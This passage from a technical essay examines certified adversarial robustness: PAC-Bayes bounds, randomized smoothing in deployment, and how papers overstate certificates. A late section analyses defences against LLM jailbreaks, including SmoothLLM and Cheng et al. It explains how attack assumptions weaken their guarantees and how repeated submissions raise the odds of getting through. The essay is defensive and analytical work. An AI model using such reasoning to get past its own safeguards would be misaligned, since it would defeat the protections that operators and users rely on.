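Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% adds only 11 to the 5,009 and moves the bound by about 0.02 points. The inverted form is always below 1 unless the training loss is 1, so being non-vacuous in the strict sense is a low bar. With ten equally common labels, a more demanding test is whether the bound is below 90%, the adversarial risk of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

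### Certificates as training losses

Like the norm bounds, the theorem depends on the adversarial loss on the training examples, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Mustafa and colleagues replace it with a loss they can compute. They use input noise to smooth each network drawn from the posterior, then run CERTIFY, the voting procedure for smoothed classifiers, on every training image. The loss is 0 if the vote is correct and the certified radius is at least $r$, and 1 otherwise.

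The average of this loss is the certified risk on the training images, so apart from a few false certificates it cannot underestimate their adversarial risk. With $m$ sampled networks and $n$ training images, the average is

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\ell(x_i,y_i,W_j).$$

Each term in the average is the result of one per-input certificate, and the PAC-Bayes theorem turns that average into a bound for the population. For example, with a noise level of 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, an image counts as certified at radius 0.5 if the network gives the correct label to at least about 85.3% of the copies.

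Mustafa and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and a 13-layer convolutional stack with 41 million weights on CIFAR-10. During training, they attacked the smoothed network and minimised a simpler upper bound on the PAC-Bayes bound. They plot the results against the radius but give no table of values. The bounds stay below 1 on both datasets, and Mustafa and colleagues describe them as barely above the certified risk on held-out images. The gap did not change significantly in the larger network, whereas a norm bound would have grown with the network's size. Attacking a network during training usually widens the gap between training and test results, but here it improved the certificates and had little effect on the gap.

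The noise level affects the bounds as it does single certificates. At a noise level of 0.25, they were better for small radii but collapsed at radii of about 0.7 and above. With 10,000 copies, no certificate at that noise level can have a radius above 0.80.

Smoothing also makes a random network robust enough to bound. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 weights with a total length of 1, and the posterior adds noise of 0.03 to each. The average length rises to about 1.3, so a Euclidean attacker can lower the margin by about 30% more. Mustafa and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, their attacks on ordinary networks trained without smoothing succeeded more often than the certified limit for smoothed networks. This is strong evidence that the smoothed networks are more robust, because an attack underestimates the risk and a certificate overestimates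 it.

### The learned prior

Mustafa and colleagues used 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and half of the MNIST ones, to choose the centre of the prior. The bound remains valid because they computed it only on the remaining images, 15,000 for CIFAR-10 and 30,000 for MNIST. On MNIST, choosing the prior this way made the gap between training loss and bound much smaller. On CIFAR-10, a posterior trained from a prior chosen without data did no better than random guessing.

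Two experiments show how much the results depend on keeping the posterior near the prior. Removing the KL penalty from training improved the training loss but made the bound vacuous. Without dropout, which switches off random units to reduce overfitting, the prior network often reached almost 0% training error while the posterior stayed at around 50%.

The theorem assumes one prior fixed in advance, but Mustafa and colleagues compared several dropout rates and widths for the prior by looking at the resulting bounds. A union bound corrects for this by adding a small amount to the KL term. For 100 candidate priors, it adds $\ln 100 = 4.6$ to the numerator, which increases $c$ by 0.0003 with 15,000 images. Settings that affect only the posterior, such as its learning rate, need no correction because the theorem covers all posteriors at once.

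### What sampling the networks costs

The theorem concerns the average over the whole posterior, but a computer can evaluate only a finite sample of networks. Mustafa and colleagues drew 300 and corrected for the chance of an unlucky draw with a second inversion, in which $c = \ln(2/\delta')/300$. With the 1% failure probability they allowed for this step, a measured loss of 10% becomes 16.7% before accounting for the KL divergence. The correction raises the final bound in the worked case from 26.3% to 35.0%. Sampling 10,000 networks would lower it to 27.9% but take 33 times as much computation.

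The paper's main text prints the second inversion with the number of training images in place of the number of networks, and omits the $\alpha$ that allows for false certificates. The appendix gives the correct formula. The main-text version would give 26.9% in the worked case, about eight points too low. At a measured loss of 50%, the correct allowance for 300 networks is 9 points, which seems hard to reconcile with reported bounds that barely exceed the held-out results. The code is public, so readers can check which version produced the curves before relying on them.

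At the stated settings, computing the CIFAR-10 bound takes about 45 billion network runs (15,000 images × 300 networks × 10,100 noisy copies). Mustafa and colleagues report about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs for training and certification together. In a 2023 workshop version, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation, along with the restriction to random networks and Euclidean attacks. They also observed that the average error settles quickly as they sample more networks, so a sharper inequality might need fewer.

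### One network, a vote, and one image

The 26.3% is an average over networks as well as inputs, so someone who draws one network and deploys it permanently could get one with a higher risk. By Markov's inequality, at most half of the networks, weighted by the posterior, can have an adversarial risk above 52.7%, but the bound allows some to be that bad. The 26.3% applies directly if someone draws a new network for every input.

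Another option is to let the networks vote. If the vote is wrong at some altered input, at least half of the networks are wrong there, so the adversarial risk of the vote is at most twice the average risk, or 52.7% again. According to *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), this doubling is far from tight when the individual voters are weak, because their errors can cancel out, making the vote much better than the average voter.

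None of these arrangements certifies a particular new photograph, which still needs its own run of CERTIFY on the network that will classify it.

### Certifying held-out data instead

Certifying a random held-out sample gives a population bound without a prior, posterior or KL divergence. Mustafa and colleagues motivate their work by saying that existing certificates fail "to capture generalization to unseen data", which is true of a single certificate but not of a random held-out sample of them. Adding a binomial margin of error to their own held-out curve would give such a bound.

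In the worked case, the held-out bound is much tighter. If a fixed smoothed classifier has a certified risk of 10% on 10,000 held-out inputs, its population risk is at most 10.5% with 95% confidence. With 500 inputs, the bound is about 12.5%. With only 30 inputs and three failures, it is 23.9%, still lower than the 26.3% PAC-Bayes bound from 60,000 training examples with a KL of 5,000.

Learning the prior from data narrows the difference because it brings back a form of held-out testing. Suppose the prior is learned from 35,000 images and has a certified risk of 10% on the other 15,000. Without further training, the KL divergence is 0 and the PAC-Bayes bound is 11.0%, against 10.4% from the binomial calculation. Training on the 15,000 images improves the bound only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the increase in KL divergence. With a KL divergence of 100, the loss would have to fall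 from 10% to about 7.5% to keep the bound at 11.0%.

In return, the training bound allows all the data to be used for learning and the guarantee to be optimised directly. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all posteriors at once, whereas comparing many posteriors on one held-out set requires a correction for the number compared. These advantages could matter when labelled examples are scarce. On the usual image benchmarks, holding out a few thousand images takes less computation and gives a tighter bound that applies to a fixed classifier rather than a randomised one.

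### PAC-Bayes bounds on other quantities

A PAC-Bayes bound on "adversarial" risk may apply to a quantity smaller than the true adversarial risk. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) replaces the worst perturbation with random ones. Its averaged risk is the probability that a majority vote misclassifies an input after one random perturbation. Its averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of several random perturbations causes an error. Both are at most the true adversarial risk, so an upper bound on either is not necessarily an upper bound on the true adversarial risk.

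For the classifier on the line with threshold 0.6, a uniformly random shift of up to 0.05 gives an averaged risk of 10%. With 100 random shifts, the averaged-max risk is 14.9%, almost the true adversarial risk of 15%. Random search works much worse in high dimensions. In a 784-pixel image, a random change of length 1 typically moves the input only 1/28 of that distance in the attacker's best direction.

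Viallard and colleagues therefore don't sample blindly. They attack the prior's majority vote, then add small random noise to the result. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with voters trained against such attacks and a Euclidean limit of 1, they obtained these figures for votes cast as plain yes or no:

| Quantity | Measured on test data | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged risk | 2.1% | 6.5% |
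| Averaged-max risk, 100 changes | 2.5% | 14.3% |

An ordinary attack on the same models succeeded on 2.8% of test images, which is below both bounds but doesn't rule out a stronger attack. In theory, the averaged risk cannot exceed the adversarial risk, but for the undefended model it was 26.3%, higher than the 24.5% found by the ordinary attack. Either the attack missed failures or the added noise pushed some images slightly past the perturbation limit. Viallard and colleagues also prove that the true risk exceeds the averaged one by at most a distance between the distributions of random and worst-case inputs. Mustafa and colleagues object that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice.

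Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a majority vote with noise on both the weights and the inputs. Their bound covers attacks only within a radius that can differ from input to input, so it gives a different guarantee from a bound at one fixed radius. Both the bound and the radius depend partly on the weights' spectral norms (how much each layer can stretch its input).

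The guarantee for a vote instead of a random network is also expensive. Before attacks enter, their basic lemma adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

to the training loss at a chosen margin. In the worked case this term alone is 1.16. It would have to fall to 0.163 to match the 26.3%, which requires a KL of about 84 instead of 5,000. Jin and colleagues use the theory mainly to design a training penalty that lowers spectral norms, and their experiments support it as a way of improving certified robustness.

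In regression, where the answer is a number, the bound isn't even on an error rate. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, bound the expected adversarial negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the model finds the true answer after the worst allowed change to the input. For a linear model with weights $\theta$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a Euclidean attacker of size $r$, it has an exact formula:

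$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\big(|y-\theta\cdot x| + r\|\theta\|\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The attacker adds $r\|\theta\|$ to the size of the prediction error, so the training loss can be computed without a certifier. Sabanayagam and colleagues prove bounds for the usual Bayesian posterior and for one fitted to this adversarial loss. The bounds hold even if the attacker is stronger at test time than in training. Unlike the classification bounds, they assume that a linear model with Gaussian noise generated the data.

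A bound on this loss can still limit the share of inputs with a large worst-case error. Subtracting the constant and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives a bound on the average squared worst-case error. If that average is at most 0.5, then by Markov's inequality the worst-case error exceeds 2 with probability at most 12.5%, over both the next input and the weights drawn from the posterior.

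## Using certificates on inputs as they arrive

An auditor has labels for the test set and knows that nobody has tampered with it. In deployment, the classifier receives an input $\tilde x$, which may be the original $x$ or a version that an attacker has altered. The operator knows neither $x$ nor the true label, and can run the certifier only on $\tilde x$.

### From the received input to the clean one

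Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most $r$, and the certifier issues a certificate of radius $r$ at the received input $\tilde x$. The classifier $f$ then returns the same label at every point within $r$ of $\tilde x$. The clean input $x$ is one of these points, so $f(\tilde x) = f(x)$, which is the label the classifier would have returned without an attacker. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard rule, which is to return the label if the received input has a certificate and to abstain otherwise.

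Suppose the classifier on the line returns 1 above 0.6, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.05. If 0.66 arrives, the clean input lies between 0.61 and 0.71, where the answer is always 1. If 0.62 arrives, the clean input may have been 0.58, where the answer is 0, so the system abstains.

The argument relies on distance being the same in both directions. This isn't true when an attacker can only insert words into a text, because getting back to the clean text means deleting them. The certificate at the received text must then cover deletions.

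With randomized smoothing, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the noise, provided the system draws that noise after the attacker has chosen $\tilde x$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* therefore assumes fresh noise for every query. A server that reuses a known random seed breaks this condition, because an attacker can search offline for an input that gets a misleading vote under that seed's noise.

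The label may still be wrong, as it is at 0.53, and a certified input may also have been altered. If an attacker moves 0.70 to 0.66, the altered input still gets a certificate, but this does no harm because the answer is the same. If an attacker breaks the limit and moves 0.66 to 0.54, the altered input gets a certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius measures the distance to the nearest change of label, which for an altered input may be the distance back to the correct answer.

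### How often a certified answer is right

An operator who sees a certified label wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Over inputs drawn from the data distribution, this is

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{certified}] = \frac{\Pr[\text{certified and correct}]}{\Pr[\text{certified}]} = \frac{\text{certified accuracy}}{\text{certified ratio}}.$$

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports both quantities for smoothed ImageNet classifiers. At a radius of 0.14, a ResNet-50 network has a certified accuracy of 56.08% and a certified ratio of 70.06%, so about 20% of its certified answers are wrong. The paper doesn't formally define either term, but it calculates the share of rejected inputs as one minus the certified ratio, which fits the meaning used here.

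The table extends the calculation to other radii and to a vision transformer that classifies images after a diffusion model removes the noise. Both classifiers use a noise level of 0.5. At radius 0, a certificate means only that the vote had a clear winner.

| Radius | ResNet-50: certified | Certified and right | Right among certified | Transformer: certified | Certified and right | Right among certified |
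|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 76.2% | 91.8% | 59.4% | 64.7% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 80.0% | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 82.6% | 79.0% | 55.2% | 69.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 87.1% | 68.4% | 51.6% | 75.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 48.2% | 80.6% |

The transformer has higher certified accuracy than the ResNet at every radius from 0.25 upwards, but its certified answers are less reliable. At 0.25, 30% of them are wrong, compared with 17% for the ResNet. The transformer certifies many more photographs, including many that it mislabels. An operator who acts on each certified label would not see this from certified accuracy alone.

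The share of certified answers that are right also depends on the task. For sorting news articles into four topics, the same paper reports a certified ratio of 89.3% and a certified accuracy of 84.7% when the attacker may make one edit, so the share is about 95%.

These shares are averages over certified inputs. In live use, the operator can track only the certified ratio from this calculation, because counting certificates needs no labels but measuring certified accuracy does. A falling ratio can warn of a change in the data or of an attack.

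### How an attack changes that share

An attacker who stays within the limit cannot cause a certified mistake, because every certified answer matches the answer on the clean input. The attacker can still lower the share of certified answers that are right by perturbing correctly classified inputs so that they lose their certificates, and misclassified inputs so that they gain them.

In the line example, 90% of clean inputs have a certificate and 5% of all clean inputs have one for a wrong answer, so one certified answer in 18 is wrong. An attacker can leave every input between 0.6 and 0.7 uncertified by moving it closer to the threshold. The attacker can also move mislabelled inputs between 0.55 and 0.6 down by 0.05, which gives them certificates. After the attack, the certified ratio is still 90%, but one certified answer in nine is wrong.

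The same reasoning works for smoothing. Cohen and colleagues cite a result showing that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $d/\sigma$ when the input moves by $d$, so the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $d$. A correct answer is therefore sure to keep a certificate of radius $r$ after an attack of size $r$ only if its radius on the clean input was at least $2r$. The same attack can give a wrong label a certificate of radius $r$ only if that label already had at least half the vote on the clean input.

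For the ResNet and an attacker limited to 0.25, these conditions mean that at least 47.6% of photographs are certified and classified correctly, and at most about 18.8% are certified and misclassified. Up to 28% of certified answers could therefore be wrong, compared with 17% without an attack. These figures ignore sampling error in the radii and assume an attacker who finds the worst perturbation for every photograph.

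### When the attacker chooses the input

An adversarial risk of 5% limits an attacker who must work with whatever input turns up. Many attackers can pick. If an attacker has 50 independently drawn photographs and needs only one success, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92.3\%.$$

With 90 photographs, the chance that at least one works is 99%. An attacker with a copy of the network can test all of them offline, so the operator may see only the one that works. Keeping the chance below 5% with 50 photographs would require an adversarial risk of about 0.1%.

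A risk bound is relevant only if clean inputs follow the deployment distribution and the adversary does not control that distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states this as its main assumption. A hospital scan that someone alters in transit fits the assumption. An attacker who picks the easiest of 50 road signs to alter violates it. A spammer violates it completely, because they write the whole email and can choose one that the distribution rarely produces. Such inputs barely affect the average risk, however badly the classifier handles them.

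The share of certified answers that are correct has the same weakness. If the model mislabels one in five certified photographs, an attacker who tries ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one error without altering any of them.

A certificate at the received input holds no matter who chose that input, because the proof doesn't depend on the input distribution. But there is no clean version of the spam email for the classifier's answer to match, so the certificate guarantees only that similar emails get the same label.

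### Choosing α for a stream of queries

Each smoothing certificate has its own chance $\alpha$ of being false, and these chances add up over a stream just as they do over a test set. At the usual $\alpha = 0.001$, a million queries allow up to 1,000 expected false certificates. The table shows the cost of lowering it, with 100,000 noisy copies per query:

| α per query | Expected false certificates in a million queries | Largest possible radius | Radius if 99% of copies agree |
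|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | at most 1,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| One in a million | at most 1 | 3.64σ | 2.27σ |
| One in a billion | at most 0.001 | 3.53σ | 2.26σ |

With the last setting, the chance of any false certificate in a million queries is at most 0.1%, and a typical radius shrinks by less than 2%. The radius shrinks more with fewer copies. At 1,000 copies, lowering the allowed failure probability from 0.001 to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius from 2.46σ to 2.04σ.

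A small $\alpha$ also protects against an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly, which has the same effect as rerunning CERTIFY. Over a thousand submissions, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to one in a billion reduces the maximum chance of any false certificate from 63% to one in a million.

If the operator doesn't know how many queries will come, the method Voráček used for repeated looks at one vote also works here. Giving query number $k$ a failure probability of $0.001/(k(k+1))$ keeps the total failure probability below 0.1%, however many queries arrive. The millionth query gets about $10^{-15}$, which still allows a radius of up to 3.4σ.

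Computing time is the harder constraint. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each photograph, so certifying a million would take one graphics card of the same kind about three and a half years. This is the motive for faster methods such as *RRISE*, which predict the radius with a trained model but whose guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each input separately.

### Who handles an abstention

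For the ResNet at radius 0.25, 35.1% of clean photographs get no certificate, and a further 11.3% get a certificate for the wrong label. Certified risk counts both groups as failures, which gives 46.4%. If reviewers correctly label the photographs without certificates, only the 11.3% remain as failures, but a service that receives a million photographs a day would send reviewers about 351,000 of them.

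An attacker can lengthen the review queue. Photographs with a clean radius between 0.25 and 0.5 can lose their certificate after a change of at most 0.25, so the share without one could rise to 45.3%. An attacker who only wants to overload the reviewers can submit ambiguous images instead of subtly altered ones. If the system runs a quick check first and the full certifier only on inputs that fail it, the same tactic also increases the computation required.

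The operator could return the label anyway and mark it as uncertified. This helps with correct answers whose clean radius is between 0.25 and 0.5, about 6% of photographs. An attack of size 0.25 may remove their certificate, but the vote still gives the right label. The operator cannot tell these answers apart from ones that the attacker has changed, so the marked label is useful only if a mistake would do little harm. If a mistake would do serious harm, the system needs a person or a safe default action, though an attacker can deliberately trigger a default such as braking.

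### Whether certified robustness implies security

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. They mainly object that academic papers describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which requires knowing the true label. A deployed system doesn't know the true label, and it can compute certificates for both clean and attacked inputs. Attacked inputs may generally have smaller certified radii because they lie near decision boundaries, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They conclude that certification currently gives reliable, actionable information only when an input fails to get a certificate.

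That conclusion is too strong for an operator who has good reason to believe the attacker stays within the limit $r$. The operator then doesn't need to know whether the input is clean, because the model's answer is the same either way. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee, so the practical disagreement is about whether anyone can justify the limit.

A certificate measured in one distance may cover only very small changes measured in another. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, and a Euclidean certificate of radius 0.5. If an attacker can change every pixel value, the certificate covers changes of at most $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ per value, about a third of one brightness level. Rotations and other geometric changes usually exceed such limits. An input altered in a way outside the perturbation set can still receive a certificate, so a certificate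 is not evidence that the attacker stayed within the set.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who knows an input's certified radius can skip smaller changes, which won't work, and start searching at that distance. Cohen and colleagues' attacks succeeded within twice the certified radius on 53% of photographs, which suggests that the radius is a useful guide for attackers. But hiding certificates does little against someone who has the model's weights, since that person can run the certifier too.

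Cullen and colleagues answer two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is still an improvement. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other security measures, and they call this security theatre. They support the prediction by analogy with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where promises of privacy can turn into advertising. The analogy is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of how certificate users behave. The second objection is that certificates are still a research tool for technical users, who can be expected to read the caveats. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without that background will also rely on the results and may overestimate them.

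Most of their proposals concern what to report with a certificate. They want researchers to use a common format to report computing time, memory use and how far the computation can run in parallel. They also want each radius put in context, because a radius of 2 might enclose every example in one dataset but only the input itself in another. Finally, they recommend treating a certificate as one of several signals in an organisation's risk assessment, alongside screening rules and human operators.

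## How published claims move from one reading to the other

An abstract usually has room for one sentence about robustness, with one percentage in it. That sentence fills in two or three of the six fields of the claim form, and readers supply the rest from habit. Some of these omissions are harmless, but others change what the percentage means.

### From a share of the test set to a robust classifier

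Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, 2018) trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits. According to their abstract, no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 "can cause more than 35% test error". For each pair of labels, they solved an optimisation problem that gives an upper limit on how far any such attack can shift the difference between the two scores. A test image passes if the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by more than the limit for that pair, and the 35% is the share of images that fail. So on at least 65% of the test digits, the network's answer is correct and stays the same after any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. This claim has no confidence level because the calculation involves no random draw.

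The abstract uses "certificate" for both a bound at "a given network and test input" and the 35% figure, which summarises thousands of such bounds. The introduction more clearly describes the 35% as a share of the test examples.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deeper networks with a linear relaxation. They write that their method can produce a classifier "provably robust to any norm-bounded adversarial attack". These are the classifiers they trained:

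| Data | Largest change per coordinate | Ordinary error | Error under their strongest attack | No certificate of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activity from sensors | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The phrase "provably robust" doesn't reflect the range in the last column, from 6% to 41%. It is literally true only of their two-dimensional toy example, where every training point had a certificate. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) make the same shift in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* when they define certified defences as "provably robust against all attackers in some family".

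Wong and Kolter also state in their abstract that their digit classifier "provably has less than 5.8% test error for any adversarial attack". The measured value is 5.82%, so the claim is wrong by a few images. The network has a certificate and the correct label on 9,418 of 10,000 test digits. The paper gives two values for house numbers, 40.67% in the table and 42.09% in the text.

The same abstract also describes the method as "guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples". The detector flags every input without a certificate for the predicted label, so it catches every attack within the limit that turns a right answer into a wrong one. This guarantee means little without the rate of false alarms, because a detector that flags every input also meets it. In the same experiments, the ordinary digit network had an error of 1.07% and no certificates, so the detector would flag about 99% of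 its clean digits. With the specially trained network, it would flag at most 5.82%.

### From the test set to the population

Wong and Kolter write that generalisation guarantees, which some earlier work offers, are "not something we address in this paper". Their 5.82% therefore applies only to the digits they tested. If those digits are independent draws that played no part in training or in choosing the network, the population value is at most about 6.2% with 95% confidence.

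The difference between accuracy on the test images and accuracy on the population is small with 10,000 images, but not with 500. The abstract by Cohen and colleagues reports "a certified top-1 accuracy of 49%" on ImageNet, where "top-1" means that only the highest-ranked label counts. The figure comes from 500 images, a detail given in the body of the paper, though a reader of the abstract could easily assume that it covers all 50,000 in the validation set. With 500 images, the 95% interval for the population is 44.5% to 53.5%. If another team certified 51% of a different 500 images, the two-point gain would be smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 3.2 points.

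### From confidence over noise to a share of inputs

Cohen and colleagues correctly state that their 0.1% failure probability applies to each run of CERTIFY. A reader who sees "99.9% confidence" next to "ImageNet" could still think the guarantee covers 99.9% of the photographs, when only 49% were both certified and correctly classified.

Some terms make this mistake easier. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses "average-case robustness" to mean the probability that a prediction stays the same in a region around one point. The average is over perturbations, so a value of 99.9% describes a single image. In randomized smoothing, this probability is the vote share.

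*RRISE* treats the two quantities as equivalent in an experiment. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote share from the clean image, so one run replaces thousands of runs on noisy copies. The surrogate sometimes predicts too high a share, so the researchers measure its overestimates on calibration images, choose an offset large enough to cover most of them, and subtract it from every later prediction. The abstract calls the results "provably conservative certified radii".

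For a new image drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration images, the proof shows that the reduced vote share is a valid lower bound with probability at least $1-\beta-\gamma$. Here $\beta$ allows for noise in the calibration votes, and $\gamma$ allows for images on which the surrogate overshoots by more than the offset. In the main experiments, $\beta+\gamma$ is 0.25. The appendix includes results for stricter values down to 0.01.

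To match confidence levels, the researchers also set $\alpha = 0.25$ for ordinary smoothing, but the guarantees differ. With CERTIFY, each image has at most a 25% chance, over fresh noise, of getting a false certificate. The surrogate uses no noise after calibration, so an image with too large a radius gets the same radius every time, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The offset is chosen so that the surrogate overshoots on about 25% of calibration images. A smaller share of certificates will be false, because the calibration compares the surrogate with a cautious estimate of the vote share and real classifiers are often more robust than the worst case.

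The abstract also states that "whenever the calibrated radius is positive, the surrogate's prediction provably matches the smoothed classifier's". But the 25% limit on failures applies to all images together, not separately to those with a positive radius. On CIFAR-10, the method certified and correctly classified 70.3% of test images. If every failure fell on one of these images, up to 25/70.3, or 36%, of their certificates could rest on an invalid bound. The paper's formal corollary has the same conditional wording and the same gap.

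The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. The researchers name distribution shift as a limitation, but an attack is a shift too, since an altered image is not a random draw from the clean distribution. CERTIFY does not need this assumption. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also replaces sampling with a calculation that takes less computation, and the warning is in its subtitle, "Efficient Proxy Certificates with Marginal Guarantees". A marginal guarantee holds on average over random inputs, so it may fail for a particular one.

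### From unchanged to correct

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* defines a certification as a neighbourhood in which the classifier's predictions are constant, then says its purpose is to guarantee that "no perturbed adversarial examples exist" there. The second statement does not follow from the first, because a certified prediction can be wrong. Cullen and colleagues object to this confusion in their position paper, yet even they write in its background section that certified defences guarantee regions where "no adversarial example exists".

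*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) distinguishes the two readings and proposes a learner that returns a radius within which its prediction equals the true label of the original input. This guarantee requires an assumption about how inputs determine labels, as does any guarantee of correctness at a single input.

### From a population bound to one input, and from many networks to one

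In their abstract, Mustafa and colleagues criticise existing certificates as "limited to individual input examples" and instead offer "certificates that predict the model's performance and robustness on unseen test samples". Readers may conclude that each unseen sample now has a certificate, but the theorem bounds only an average. Earlier papers on PAC-Bayes bounds had already used "certificate" this way, calling a bound on population risk a "risk certificate".

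"The model's" also suggests a single network, but the bound is on an average over randomly drawn networks as well as over inputs. Mustafa and colleagues do use the word "stochastic" in the title and abstract. The full claim has the same form as the 97%-confidence risk bound used earlier to illustrate the six fields.

*RRISE* has a related problem. Its radius applies to the smoothed classifier, but users receive the surrogate's answer. The proof shows that the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant within the radius, but the surrogate's answer may still change there.

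### A "certificate of safety" for a language model

A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker writes or alters to make a chatbot answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In the abstract of *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) call their method "a deterministic certificate of safety" and base its guarantee on "the statistical stability of an ensemble".

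Both descriptions can apply to different steps of a calculation. Suppose an attacker can replace 5 words in a text of 100, and the system answers many copies that each keep 10 random words. The probability that a copy contains none of the replaced words is

$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10} = 58.4\%.$$

The attack can therefore change at most 41.6% of the votes, so if more than 91.6% of copies lead to a refusal, the majority still refuses after the attack. This step is exact, but the refusal share has to be estimated, because there are about 17 trillion possible copies and a real system can run only a sample. The full claim for such a system therefore needs a failure probability over the copies it draws.

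The word "safety" also overstates what the calculation shows. If the model answers a harmful request without any attack, the certificate shows only that it continues to do so. Cheng and colleagues also report that their method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a measured result, not a certified one.

An earlier method, SmoothLLM, shows how a guarantee can depend on a property of the attack. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal result. If each copy independently avoids the jailbreak with probability $a$, the defence works with probability

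$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt a^t(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

With 10 copies and $a = 0.8$, this probability of success is 99.4%. It is denoted $\alpha$ in the source, although in smoothing papers $\alpha$ is a probability of failure. The 99.4% is taken over the random characters for one prompt, so an attacker who submits the same prompt 200 times has a 72% chance of getting through at least once.

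To calculate $a$, the theorem assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least $k$ of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested two kinds of attack and found that their success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The older guarantee therefore overstates the protection, although the paper calls it overly conservative. If one in five attacks survives the changes, $a$ falls from 0.8 to 0.64 and the defence probability falls from 99.4% to 89.3%. The paper's replacement assumes that attacks fail with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, with values taken from measured attacks. Applying it to future attacks still requires an argument that they behave like the measured ones.

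*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a narrower, well-specified claim. It bounds the probability that one prompt produces a harmful output, with 99% confidence over the sampled outputs, and gives separate intervals for two settings of the model's randomness. If 1,000 outputs are all harmless, the interval runs from 0 to 0.53%. The bound does not account for an attacker, so it cannot replace a robustness certificate.

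### When shorthand is good enough

Specialists read "certified accuracy" as a share of a test set, and most of these papers define their terms in the body. Wong and Kolter note that even when a certificate exists, the network "could still be predicting the wrong class." Cohen and colleagues keep the word "approximate" when they plot smoothing against a method without noise. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) defines certified robust accuracy on a finite set and calls it a "conservative" proxy for robust accuracy. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) distinguishes a percentage measured on held-out data from its expected value.

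*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under attack with certified accuracy at the same numerical limit, 0.25, although the attack limits the change to each feature and the certificate limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. With 49 features, changing each one by 0.25 moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 1.75, seven times the certified radius. The paper cautiously calls the comparison "a consistency check, not a proof".

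This defence works when a specialist can reconstruct the full claim from the abstract, as with the 35% and the 5.8%, but not when a missing number changes the meaning. A specialist would not guess a failure probability of 25% from "provably conservative", especially when the norm in the field is 0.1%.

There is little evidence of harm outside research. Cullen and colleagues suggest that in small organisations, recording certifications may be enough to satisfy auditors, in which case a benchmark percentage would serve as security documentation. They give no example of an organisation that did so, or of a user whom a certificate misled. One example of harm within research is in the *RRISE* experiments, which compare a guarantee for each image with an average over images as if both had the same confidence level.

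### A reviewer's checklist

1. What is the percentage a share of? It may be test images, noisy copies, networks, attack attempts or possible training samples.
2. How many inputs did the researchers test, and how did they choose them?
3. Does the score require the correct label, or only an unchanged one?
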